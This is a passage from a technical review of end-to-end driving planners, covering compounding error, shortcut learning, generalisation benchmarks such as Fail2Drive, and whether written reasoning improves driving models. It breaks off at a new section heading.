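Compounding error affects planners much more than predictors. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that a model that only forecasts other people's motion doesn't act on its forecasts, so its errors don't build up in the same way. For example, a forecast that the car at the stop sign will roll forward doesn't move that car. But errors do build up if engineers use the forecasting network to drive, querying it again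 at every step.

### Letting the network make its own mistakes

Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, is the standard remedy. Engineers first train a network on an expert's recordings and let it drive. They then ask the expert what to do in each state the network reached, add the answers to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. Each round adds examples of how to recover from the network's own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 that the extra loss grows in proportion to T instead of T² if the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited loss and the network learns to imitate the expert well in these new states.

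An easier alternative is to disturb the expert's demonstrations. Rahmani and colleagues describe two such methods: DART adds noise to the expert's actions during recording, and ChauffeurNet perturbs the recorded trajectories afterwards. Both produce examples of recovery without further questions to the expert, but engineers have to guess which mistakes the network will make.

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) looked for the mismatch in SimLingo, a recent planner that drives from a front camera and learned from recordings of an expert in the CARLA simulator. Time to collision is how long a car would take to hit another road user if both continued as they were. These times were much shorter when SimLingo drove than in its training data. Of 68 failed routes, 53 involved a collision.

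The comparison doesn't separate the effect of SimLingo's own driving from that of the test routes, which include planned hazards that may make them more demanding than the training routes. Measuring the expert's times to collision on the same test routes would show how much of the difference comes from SimLingo's driving. In one pictured case, a fire engine is already visible as it crosses a junction, but SimLingo keeps accelerating and hits it. This case fits the explanation preferred by Zhong and colleagues, who suspect that SimLingo had learned almost entirely from junction crossings that went well.

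They first tried a conventional version of DAgger, with an expert called PDM-Lite that knows the exact position of every road user. When PDM-Lite predicts a collision, it brakes along a fixed route, which may not be enough once the network has put the car in a dangerous position. In a simple motion simulation, 30% of the plans the expert recommended in the two seconds before it took over would still have led to a collision, rising to 43% in the last second. The network was therefore being trained partly on plans that would lead to collisions.

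RoG-DAgger makes three changes:

- The expert can move its path up to 3 metres sideways and, at junctions, keep part of its speed instead of stopping.
- In one of two data-collection runs, the expert takes over close to the last moment at which it can still find a way out.
- The expert ignores road users outside the network's camera view.

The last change also removes one way for the network to learn shortcuts. If the expert brakes for a car that the network can't see, the network can only link the braking to something else in the image.

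The table shows the results. The driving score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. The short routes are from the Bench2Drive benchmark.

| System | Short routes, score | Short routes, success | Long routes, score | Unfamiliar scenarios, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 85.07 | 67.27% | 22 | 55% |
| Conventional DAgger | 87.85 | 66.66% | not given | not given |
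| RoG-DAgger | 90.34 | 73.51% | 44 | 66% |
| PDM-Lite, the original expert | 97.02 | 92.27% | 73 | not given |

Conventional DAgger did not raise the success rate on short routes, so letting a network make its own mistakes is not enough if the corrections are poor. The expert in RoG-DAgger completed only 82% of the short routes, well below PDM-Lite, but the network trained with it performed better. Without states from before the takeover, success fell to 68%.

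The doubled score on long routes is the most encouraging result, because a planner has more time to drift on them. The low starting score of 22 isn't in itself evidence that errors compound, because these routes are about ten times as long, and even a planner whose errors never built up would have more chances to commit an infraction. On the familiar half of the benchmark with unfamiliar scenarios, RoG-DAgger completed about as many routes as SimLingo but had a slightly lower driving score (80.2 against 82.6).

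### A good score without cameras

A planner can also look competent in ordinary driving without having learned to use its camera images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Ego-MLP, a small network with no camera input. It receives only a navigation command and the car's ego status (its velocity, acceleration and heading). They compared its planned paths on nuScenes with those of VAD and of UniAD, an end-to-end planner that detects road users, maps the road and forecasts motion before it plans.

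| Planner | Distance from human path | Planned collisions | Paths that cross a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| VAD with ego status in its planner | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| The same VAD, speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

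Measured by distance, the network without cameras is almost twice as accurate as UniAD. The main reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where a driver usually keeps the same speed and direction for the next three seconds.

Suppose a car travels straight at 10 metres per second, and a planner that interprets the whole scene correctly has to estimate the car's speed from images. If its estimate is wrong by 5%, its predicted position is off by half a metre after one second and 1.5 metres after three. The benchmark averages the errors up to one, two and three seconds, then takes the mean of those three averages, which here is about 0.63 m. Ego-MLP's average error is lower because it receives the speed as an input. The planner with the 5% error could still be the safer driver if a pedestrian stepped out, because it would have detected the pedestrian.

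The experiments with VAD show how strongly a network can rely on its ego status. Blank camera images reduced VAD's object detection score to zero but moved its planned paths only 9 cm further from the human ones on average, while a wrong speed reading ruined the paths. Li and colleagues conclude that the planner makes little use of its cameras. The distance score supports this, but the blank images also raised planned collisions by 64% and kerb crossings by 50%, so the cameras did matter in a small share of scenes, which barely affect the average distance.

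An average collision rate can favour a planner that has learned less about the road. When Li and colleagues added a mapping task to the training of their own simple planner, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Turns make up only 13% of the test scenes, so the overall rate rose, and an engineer relying on it would remove the mapping task.

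Optimising one open-loop score can also worsen behaviour that the score doesn't measure. UniAD has a final step that moves its planned path away from other road users. This step reduced planned collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but increased kerb crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. A model can also have a low kerb-crossing rate when its plans are poor. With its speed input set to zero, VAD planned to stay almost still and had a kerb-crossing rate of only 1.23%, although its paths were on average over 6 metres from the human ones.

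Open-loop tests don't show the consequences of this. At each moment, the test gives the network the speed that a human driver chose, which already reflects the red light or the queue ahead. A network that holds the speed it reads is therefore relying on the human's judgement. When the network drives, the speed it reads results from its own earlier decisions, so the input no longer contains the human's judgement.

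*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) shows how poorly open-loop error, the distance from a human driver's path, can predict driving. Look tested sixteen hand-written planners on nuScenes in open loop and then in closed loop in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images. The planner with the lowest error, 0.735 m, scored 34.9 out of 100 when it drove, while another with nearly twice the error, 1.341 m, scored 35.7. The planner that drove best scored 41.8 but ranked sixth in open loop. Across all sixteen, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The weak correlation can't come from copying a human driver, because these planners didn't learn from recordings, so it reflects a limit of the distance measure itself.

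Li and colleagues' result therefore shows that a low average error on mostly straight roads is weak evidence that UniAD and VAD drive well in ordinary traffic. The belief that end-to-end models have mastered common situations is based on this kind of evidence. The result doesn't show that either model drives badly in ordinary traffic.

### Copying at a standstill

A model that relies on the car's own motion fails visibly once the car has stopped. In recordings of a driver waiting at a red light, the right action is to stay still in every frame but the last. A network that learns "if the speed is zero, stay at zero" is therefore almost always right on these frames without using the light. When the network controls the car itself (closed loop), it stops at its first red light and never moves again.

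In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem and measured it in CARLA. Their network received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. They counted the trips that failed because the car stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

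The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. Codevilla and colleagues trained versions of the model on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and in most conditions the 10-hour version completed the most trips. They explain that examples of the most common behaviour increased faster than the variety of the data, so extra hours mostly strengthened the correlation between being stopped and staying stopped. The recordings came from a rule-based expert in a single small town, so they were probably more repetitive than recordings from a large fleet of human drivers would be.

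One remedy is to train the network to predict the car's speed from the image as an extra task. The network then has to use visual signs of how fast a car should be going, such as a green light or free space ahead, so it depends less on the speed reading. In a new town and new weather, this raised the share of completed trips from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to start moving.

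*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* presents a training method that directly discourages this copying. A second network is trained to recover the previous action from the main network's internal representation, while the main network is trained to make this difficult. The method greatly reduced copying on six simulated control tasks with positions and speeds as input. With images as input, the improvement was not yet significant, which is a serious limitation for a planner that uses cameras.

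Codevilla and colleagues also found failures in a familiar town. In the town and weather of its training data, their network completed 97% of trips on empty streets but only 42% in dense traffic. On empty streets in a new town with new weather, it completed 90%. Heavy traffic, an everyday situation, therefore lowered the completion rate much more than the change of town and weather did. The network is old and learned from ten hours of driving, so these percentages are weak evidence about current planners.

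### Ordinary to people, scarce in the data

Sun and colleagues' LSTM wrongly forecast that stopped vehicles would start moving, whereas Codevilla and colleagues' planner stayed stopped when it should have moved. The difference probably comes from the data. Most vehicles in the roundabout recordings were moving, while in the CARLA recordings a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped for the next frame. Each network seems to have learned what usually happened next in its data and applied it too widely.

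A scene can be common even when the event that matters in it is rare. The training data may contain thousands of frames of a car waiting at a red light but very few of it pulling away. Counting how often "a car at a red light" appears in the data would therefore overstate how many examples the network has had of the car starting to move.

Sun and colleagues call stopped vehicles "relatively rare events", which is accurate for their dataset, but a car meets stopped traffic on almost every trip through a city. The claim that end-to-end models fail only on rare inputs is therefore consistent with this example if "rare" means scarce in the training data, but false if it means seldom met on the road. Scarcity in the training data is a poor guide to how often a robot will meet an input. Newer planners have trouble with stationary vehicles too. In Look's tests, UniAD hit a standing car in 31 of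 80 simulated scenarios. A fire engine parked across a lane, the sort of emergency scene that has troubled robotaxis, is rare both in training data and on the road.

The same ambiguity applies to compounding error. Near-collisions are rare when a careful expert drives but can be common when the network drives. How often a situation occurs depends partly on the driver, so we can't use expert recordings to establish how often the network will encounter it.

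The right fix depends on why the model fails. If the LSTM failed on stopped vehicles only because it had seen too few, adding more of them should help. Another possible cause is that it predicts a single bell curve, which can't represent both stopping and driving on, and more data wouldn't change that. Retraining the LSTM on many more stopped vehicles would help to separate the two explanations. More expert recordings made the inertia problem worse, and they would do little for compounding error, because a good expert seldom gets into the states where the network needs help.

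### Learning from consequences

Reinforcement learning addresses several of these problems at once. The network drives in a simulator and receives a reward for making progress and a penalty for collisions or leaving the lane. Its own actions lead to the situations it trains on, so it has to deal with the results of its mistakes during training. Copying its last action also stops being a good strategy, because a car that stops at a red light and never starts again earns no more reward for progress.

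Some results support this. *Look* compares published scores on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from real drives. The benchmark gives planners the exact positions of other road users. The table shows the scores, out of 100, both when other cars repeat their recorded motion and when they react to the planner.

| Planner | How it chooses | Others replay recordings | Others react |
|---|---|---|---|
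| Diffusion Planner | learned by imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| CaRL | learned by reinforcement | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |

The two learned planners score similarly when traffic follows the recordings. When other cars react, the scene can become unlike anything a human driver recorded, and the imitator loses 7 points while CaRL, a system from 2025, loses less than one. Compounding error would produce this pattern, but the planners also differ in design, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Even the imitator's lower score doesn't suggest that it fails constantly in ordinary traffic, at least when it has perfect information about where everyone is.

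The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker with camera input. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison on the short CARLA routes, MindDrive, which refines an end-to-end planner with rewards from the simulator, completed 55% of routes, while SimLingo completed 67% without closed-loop training. This shows that closed-loop training can't make up for every other difference between planners, but it doesn't show that rewards made MindDrive worse, because the two are different models. TakeVLA, which combines expert takeovers with reinforcement learning, completed 73.7%, about the same as RoG-DAgger.

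Combining imitation with rewards has also worked on real data. Rahmani and colleagues describe BC-SAC, a Waymo system that adds reinforcement learning to imitation, using more than 100,000 miles of real driving. The rewards made it considerably more robust in difficult scenarios. Imitation gives such a system humanlike habits that a reward for progress and safety would not produce by itself.

Closed-loop training has drawbacks that imitation avoids. Reinforcement learning can need millions of interactions, and a reward that leaves something out can produce unwanted behaviour. Closed-loop training in simulation also depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Rahmani and colleagues point out that popular simulators control the other vehicles with simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. In RoG-DAgger's motion simulation, other road users similarly don't react to the car over the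 next few moments. A planner trained in such traffic may learn to recover from its own mistakes but still be unprepared for a human driver who brakes, swerves or waves it through. Making simulated traffic more realistic requires better models of how people respond to one another, and engineers increasingly train these models on recordings too.

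## How do current models cope with scenarios they never trained on?

Many tests in the CARLA simulator reuse the kinds of scenario that the planners trained on, so a planner can do well by remembering how an expert handled each kind. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a test in which remembering isn't enough. It has 100 pairs of simulated routes, each about 219 metres long. The routes in a pair share the same location, traffic and destination. One contains a standard CARLA scenario, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and the other changes one thing, such as replacing the pedestrian with a deer. If a planner passes the first route but fails the second, the change is very probably the reason.

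The changed routes cover 17 new kinds of scenario. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned planners on every route with three random seeds. They measured the success rate, which is the share of routes that a planner finishes in time without any infraction, and the driving score described in the previous section. They also combined the two:

combined score = 2 · (driving score) · (success rate) / (driving score + success rate)

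The harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate stays low if either is low. On the changed routes, SimLingo had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0%, which gives a harmonic mean of 62.2.

*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several newer planners on the same routes, and the table includes three of them (BevAD, TFv6 and BridgeDrive). The last two columns give relative changes, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% fall.

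| Planner | Input | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Change in success | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | −17.6% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −23.1% |
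| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −25.0% |
| BevAD | six cameras | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.6% | −12.2% |
| TFv6 | camera and lidar | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.3% | −18.4% |
| BridgeDrive | camera and lidar | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% | −16.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | exact object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | −1.7% |

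The seven original planners lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. Relative losses make weak planners look better than they are, because a planner that already fails on a familiar route can't lose any success on the changed one. This partly explains Orion's small loss. Relative losses can also obscure how much more often a strong planner fails. BridgeDrive lost 21.1%, close to the average, but its share of failed routes rose from 5% to 25%.

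Planners that did better on familiar routes mostly did better on changed ones too, which resembles the pattern Miller and colleagues found for photographs. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 were exceptions, since both easily beat HiP-AD on familiar routes but performed about the same as HiP-AD on changed ones. Small differences in the table mean little, because one percentage point is a single route out of 100.

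### Familiar reactions in unfamiliar scenes

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four strongest of their seven planners: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. On average, the combined score of these four fell by 53.6% on routes that required behaviour seldom demonstrated in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. It fell by 33.6% where the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, but by only 7.2% where it had to slow down for something that looked unfamiliar. The planners did best on routes where the added object was irrelevant and the car only had to keep driving.

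These differences make sense if a planner responds to a new scene as it would to the most similar scene in its training data. It would brake for a deer crossing the road as it does for a pedestrian, which is correct. But it would also try to drive around two trucks blocking both lanes, as it does with ordinary parked vehicles, even though that is impossible.

A model can also detect an obstacle and fail to respond to it. In one pictured case of the blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly marked a vehicle in its path but still planned to drive at full speed. It had the smallest loss of the four models on these routes, at 26.7%, while PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5%.

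In a more extreme version, a wall stands across the road. Each of the four planners fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. Four of the five walls carry a life-size photograph of a road, and SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture and identified a car there. A good photograph might fool any camera, but TransFuser++ hit the wall too, even though it also has lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

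When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, the driving model SimLingo collided with them in 87% of runs. SimLingo generates a short description of the scene as it drives, and in these runs it often described a car or a cyclist that didn't exist. In the pictured case, it slowed down, but not enough to avoid a collision.

The clearest evidence that models rely on shortcuts comes from roadworks. CARLA's standard construction site has a large warning sign followed by cones, and the right response in training is to change lanes. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the sign, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to zero and SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. When they removed the cones but left the sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero. The site still blocked the lane in both tests. Other large obstacles absent from training were just as hard for the planners to avoid, with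 combined scores between 11 and 23. Many of these objects came from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unfamiliar visual style is unlikely to be the main problem.

The planners also made the opposite mistake of reacting to objects that were not in their way. PlanT 2.0 swerved for a construction site in the next lane and for a mailbox on the centre line. SimLingo slowed down for the construction site as if to change lanes, then usually drove on. Both drove about 10% more slowly on the routes with irrelevant objects, which hardly affects the scores but would annoy drivers behind them.

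Whether a model reacts to an animal may depend on a narrow resemblance to a familiar object. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted more reliably to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to place its "pedestrian" box around an animal's legs, so upright legs seem to be part of what it learned to detect.

Some recorded failures are less alarming than they look. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios when stickers or snow covered part of the sign. It still recognised the signs but stopped further from the line, which CARLA penalises.

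### A planner that knew where everything was

PlanT 2.0 receives privileged input, namely the exact position and type of every nearby object and a simple overhead drawing of the road, so its failures can't come from misreading an image. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built it partly to study shortcuts. A researcher can delete one cone from the list of objects and see how the planned path changes, whereas the same test on a camera-based planner requires convincingly edited images.

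PlanT 2.0 learned to plan by imitating PDM-Lite, the rule-based driver that SimLingo also imitated, on about 500,000 samples. It does well on familiar tests, with a success rate of 83.8% on Bench2Drive. But when the researchers edited its list of objects, it made the same two mistakes as on the Fail2Drive routes. It planned to swerve for a construction site outside its lane, and with the cones removed from the list, it planned to drive straight into a construction site that was in its way.

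In the next test, the construction site stayed the same but the car was placed closer to it. Avoiding the obstacle now required sharper steering, but PlanT 2.0 kept the gentle lane change it used at longer distances, and its path ran into the obstacle. PDM-Lite changes lanes in almost the same way each time, so PlanT 2.0 had memorised the shape of the manoeuvre and never had to learn how it should depend on distance.

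These failures appear even in PlanT 2.0, a model small enough to train in about six hours on two ordinary graphics cards. The paper recommends training data with more kinds of obstacle and more varied demonstrations. Its experiments diagnose the problem but don't test this remedy, though Xing and colleagues found that more varied training data reduces robot arms' reliance on shortcuts.

The exact-position planner, PlanT 2.0, may have had an advantage on the Fail2Drive routes, which are all in CARLA's Town 13. Its main version trained on that town. A version trained without Town 13 scored 13.4 on CARLA's long validation routes there, compared with 28.6 for the main version. Some of that drop is probably due to less varied training data, because Town 13 made up almost 40% of the original set. If the Fail2Drive test used the main version, its 58% success rate on changed routes would probably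 be lower in a town it hadn't trained on.

PDMLite-F2D, the planner with hand-written rules, lost only 1.7% of its combined score, but this isn't evidence that rules generalise better. Gerstenecker and colleagues made it by extending PDM-Lite to handle the new scenarios, and used it to check that the routes were solvable. Under their benchmark's rules, learned planners can't train on those scenarios. Running the original PDM-Lite on the changed routes would give a fairer comparison.

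The results also depend on CARLA's limited variety. If nearly every construction site in the training data has the same sign and cones, a planner can do well in training without learning what else might block a lane. Recordings from real roads contain many more kinds of obstacle, so a planner trained on them may not learn these particular shortcuts. Gerstenecker and colleagues say that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. It may not even be necessary, because a planner that drives well with real cameras could still fail on CARLA's artificial images.

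### Does broad pretraining help?

One possible remedy is to start from a network trained on much more than driving. SimLingo builds on a vision-language model, a network pre-trained on images and text that probably included walls, deer and hay bales. SimLingo's performance nevertheless dropped more than that of TransFuser++ and HiP-AD in the Fail2Drive test. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three planners also differ in their sensors, training data and design.

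In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) isolated the effect of pretraining. They used VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes where the car can leave its recorded path. The training recordings showed country roads on dry summer days, with cars as the only other traffic. The test scenes differed from these in one, two or three of five factors: town or country, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals.

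The driving network was a small vision transformer, which works on patches of an image. One version learned from the images alone. Three others each received features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large networks pre-trained on general images. These features stayed fixed during driving training. The table shows the share of successful drives.

| Image features | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
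|---|---|---|---|---|
| None pre-trained | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2 | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

Pre-trained features helped a great deal. BLIP-2 gave the highest success rate, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 33 metres in the time BLIP-2 takes to process one image. CLIP is almost as accurate and far more practical.

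This seems to conflict with SimLingo's result because the two tests measure different abilities. Each drive in VISTA lasted at most 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and succeeded if the car got to the end without colliding, leaving the road or failing in a similar way. The right action was nearly always to follow the road, and only the road's appearance changed, so this was mostly covariate shift. In the hardest Fail2Drive scenes, the right action changes as well. Pretraining can help a planner recognise a road in the dark without helping it decide what to do when the road is blocked.

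Averaged over the networks, moving from country to town and moving from day to night each reduced success by about 31%. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and moderate rain by 7%. These figures can help decide which recordings to collect, but they probably don't measure the named factors alone. With BLIP-2 features, the network succeeded on 60.6% of drives in town by day and 84.8% in town at night, although the night scenes differ more from the training data. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make important edges easier to see. Another possible explanation is that the two sets of recordings come from different streets, and the daytime ones are harder to drive.

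The reported benefit of more training data is also partly an effect of which drives were chosen. Mallak and Maalouf report that average success rose by 11.8 percentage points, from 45.4% to 57.2%, when the training data grew from 5 recorded drives to 14. But the 5 drives were from spring and the 14 from summer. Training on 5 summer drives gave 52.4%, so the change of season accounts for 7 points of the gain and the extra drives for only 4.8.

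Training on an additional condition can help a model even when it is tested on a different one. When the BLIP-2 version also trained on country roads at night, its success rate in town by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%. Its success rate on the original daytime roads fell only from 100% to 98.3%.

Without pre-trained features, giving the network 16 consecutive images instead of one lowered its success rate from 57.2% to 49.2%. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that history can make an imitator worse, although the study didn't test whether copying was the reason.

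### Does written reasoning help?

Some newer driving models write a description of the scene and their planned action before they act. A model that can write "the road is blocked, so I should stop" might depend less on having trained on that exact scene. SimLingo, one of these models, can also predict its path without writing anything first, so Ling and colleagues ran it both ways, several times on each of the 220 Bench2Drive routes. The writing improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

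BLUE adds a very small network to SimLingo, trained to determine from SimLingo's internal state whether it should write anything at each moment. With this network, SimLingo generated language on about a fifth of frames and completed 76.2% of the routes, compared with 66.9% when it wrote almost all the time and 69.6% when it never wrote. Simple rules for when to write, based on speed, steering or route complexity, achieved at most about 72%.

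Bench2Drive consists of scenarios that SimLingo had trained for. BLUE succeeded on 59.0% of the changed Fail2Drive routes, and SimLingo on 55.0%. But BLUE was also better on the familiar routes, so the relative drop in success rate from familiar to changed routes was almost the same, 29.8% for BLUE and 30.6% for SimLingo. Choosing when to write improved the planner overall but did not noticeably reduce its sensitivity to new scenes.

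*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests models' written reasoning on real driving recordings. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from southwest Germany, including road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h. Each model receives some or all of the first four seconds and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", then plans the next five seconds. None of the models had trained on the dataset.

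A plan is scored from 0 to 10 according to which reference path it resembles most:

| Closest reference path | Highest score |
|---|---|
| What the expert driver did | 10 |
| The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Leaving the road without a crash | 1 |
| Crash | 0 |

A plan that only loosely resembles one of the paths gets part of that path's score, and a plan that matches none of the paths gets 3.5. Jerky or winding plans then lose up to two points for comfort.

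The researchers also checked whether each model's planned path matched the actions it described in text. They extracted the steering and speed changes from the text, separately for the first three seconds and the last two, and compared them with the path. A plan counted as fully coherent if all four actions matched. They then fed the written actions to a simple model of a car's motion and scored the resulting path.

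| Model | Type | Score | Distance from expert's path | Fully coherent | Score of written actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | end-to-end, no reasoning | 3.29 | 10.90 m | – | – |
| DMAD | end-to-end, no reasoning | 3.52 | 10.04 m | – | – |
| Epona | driving world model, no reasoning | 2.74 | 17.67 m | – | – |
| AutoVLA | driving, reasoning | 3.13 | 22.12 m | 28.6% | 3.90 |
| OneVL | driving, reasoning | 3.91 | 3.70 m | 39.1% | 4.42 |
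| Alpamayo 1.5 | driving, reasoning | 4.69 | 3.30 m | 15.9% | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | driving, reasoning | 5.06 | 2.51 m | 14.0% | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | robotics, reasoning | 3.65 | 8.58 m | 50.3% | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | robotics, reasoning | 4.40 | 3.85 m | 43.5% | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | robotics, reasoning | 2.15 | 19.14 m | 2.7% | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | general, reasoning | 4.05 | 4.01 m | 38.9% | 4.10 |
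| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general, reasoning | 4.18 | 4.31 m | 33.4% | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general, reasoning | 3.57 | 8.36 m | 29.7% | 3.89 |

Most of the reasoning models scored higher than UniAD, but AutoVLA and Molmo2-ER did not. Three general-purpose models outscored UniAD even though they received only a single front image, the car's past path and the instruction. Speed may explain some of UniAD's difficulty, since it is usually trained on the nuScenes dataset, where cars reach only about 60 km/h.

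The scores are low even for the best model. Alpamayo 2's median is 3.5, the default score for a plan that matches no reference, so many of its plans probably didn't match any reference well. An average near 4 can therefore come from a mixture of good plans and unmatched ones, so it doesn't establish Wagner and colleagues' suggestion that a model typically makes a reasonable manoeuvre but ignores the instruction.

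The written reasoning contributed little to the reasoning models' advantage. Without it, Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA scored slightly better and OneVL slightly worse, with no score changing by more than 0.17. Raising the randomness of the text until it became nonsense changed the Alpamayo models' plans only moderately. Training on written explanations might still have improved what these networks learned, but larger networks, newer designs and more driving data could explain their scores just as well.

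All this fits the low coherence figures, although the measure is strict. A path counts as fully coherent only when it matches all four written actions. Alpamayo 2's paths matched 56% of individual actions, but all four in 14% of scenes.

Following the written actions raised the score for eight of the ten reasoning models but lowered it for both Alpamayo models, which had the best plans to begin with. Wagner and colleagues conclude that when a model's text and path disagree, the text is usually right. But they had tuned the motion model, which converts the text into a path, on expert drives from the same dataset, so it turned a phrase like "steer slightly left" into the sort of movement an expert would make in these scenes. The original models had no such help. Feeding the motion model a fixed instruction, such as "keep straight at the same speed", would show how much of the gain comes from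 smooth, well-tuned paths rather than from good reasoning.

The test is also open-loop, so it can't show whether a model would correct a poor plan half a second later or whether another driver would brake to make room. The researchers compared their score with closed-loop driving scores for SimLingo in CARLA and found a correlation of 0.59, stronger than the −0.45 for distance from the expert. Their score therefore explains only about 35% of the variation in closed-loop scores.

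Robot arms may benefit more from written reasoning. Wagner and colleagues cite work in which robots handled unfamiliar tasks and surroundings better after writing out their sub-goals. They also cite evidence that language models are most useful when they choose what to do and leave the movements to a separate controller. That division wouldn't remove shortcuts in the controller, such as the link between camera position and task that Xing and colleagues found.

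### Rare events with human ratings

Waymo's WOD-E2E benchmark also uses real recordings, and human raters judge what good driving would have been. Xu and colleagues selected its 4,021 segments using rules and a multimodal language model, followed by human checks. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers rejected about 70% of what it found.

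For each scene, raters find the earliest moment when the problem is visible. They then choose three different paths the car could take, at least one of which must be good, and rate each from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for problems such as danger, illegal driving or a late reaction, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Rating three paths allows for scenes with more than one acceptable response.

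A planner's path gets the full rating s of a nearby path if it stays within set distances of it. Further away, the score falls quickly:

score = s · 0.1^(r − 1), for r > 1

Here r is the deviation divided by the permitted distance. At normal speeds, the permitted distance after three seconds is 1 metre to the side or 4 metres ahead or behind. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 has r = 1.2 and scores 6.3. The benchmark uses the best match among the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any total below 4 to 4.

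The results from the 2025 challenge were close together:

| Planner | Type | Rating score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | language model with written reasoning | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | diffusion | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | language model with written reasoning | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | diffusion | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | language model with written reasoning | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | small network, no language model | 7.543 |

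The best planner used written reasoning, but AutoVLA, which also used it, barely beat a lightweight network that predicts the path directly. Because no score can fall below 4, the scores are closer together and don't show how bad the worst mistakes are. In one example, the planner turns right when every rated path turns left and still gets 4, the same score it would get for driving into a wall.

These scores are better evidence of how planners handle rare situations than unfamiliar ones. The challenge provided 2,037 training segments from the same kinds of scene, and all six planners in the table used them. Some cities appear only in the test set, but the published results don't give separate scores for them. The benchmark also has no ordinary version of each scene for comparison, so it can't show how much worse a planner does when something unusual happens.

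In a separate experiment, Waymo's researchers fine-tuned a simple planner on the rare-event segments, and its rating score rose from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding the side and rear cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several plans raised it to 7.39. The researchers give no margin of error for these gains, which are small on a scale that runs from 4 to 10.

Distance from the recorded path is again a poor substitute for human judgement. Among 19 submissions, smaller distance errors were only weakly correlated with better ratings. WayNet had one of the smallest errors, at 2.8 metres, but a lower rating score than most. The choice of measure also affects training. Poutine was trained by reinforcement learning with the rating score as the reward, while AutoVLA's reward was based on distance from the recorded path. Poutine gained more from this training, which may mean that training on human ratings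 produces better driving, or only that Poutine was trained on the measure used in the test.

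## Do planning models generalise better because they have lower capacity?

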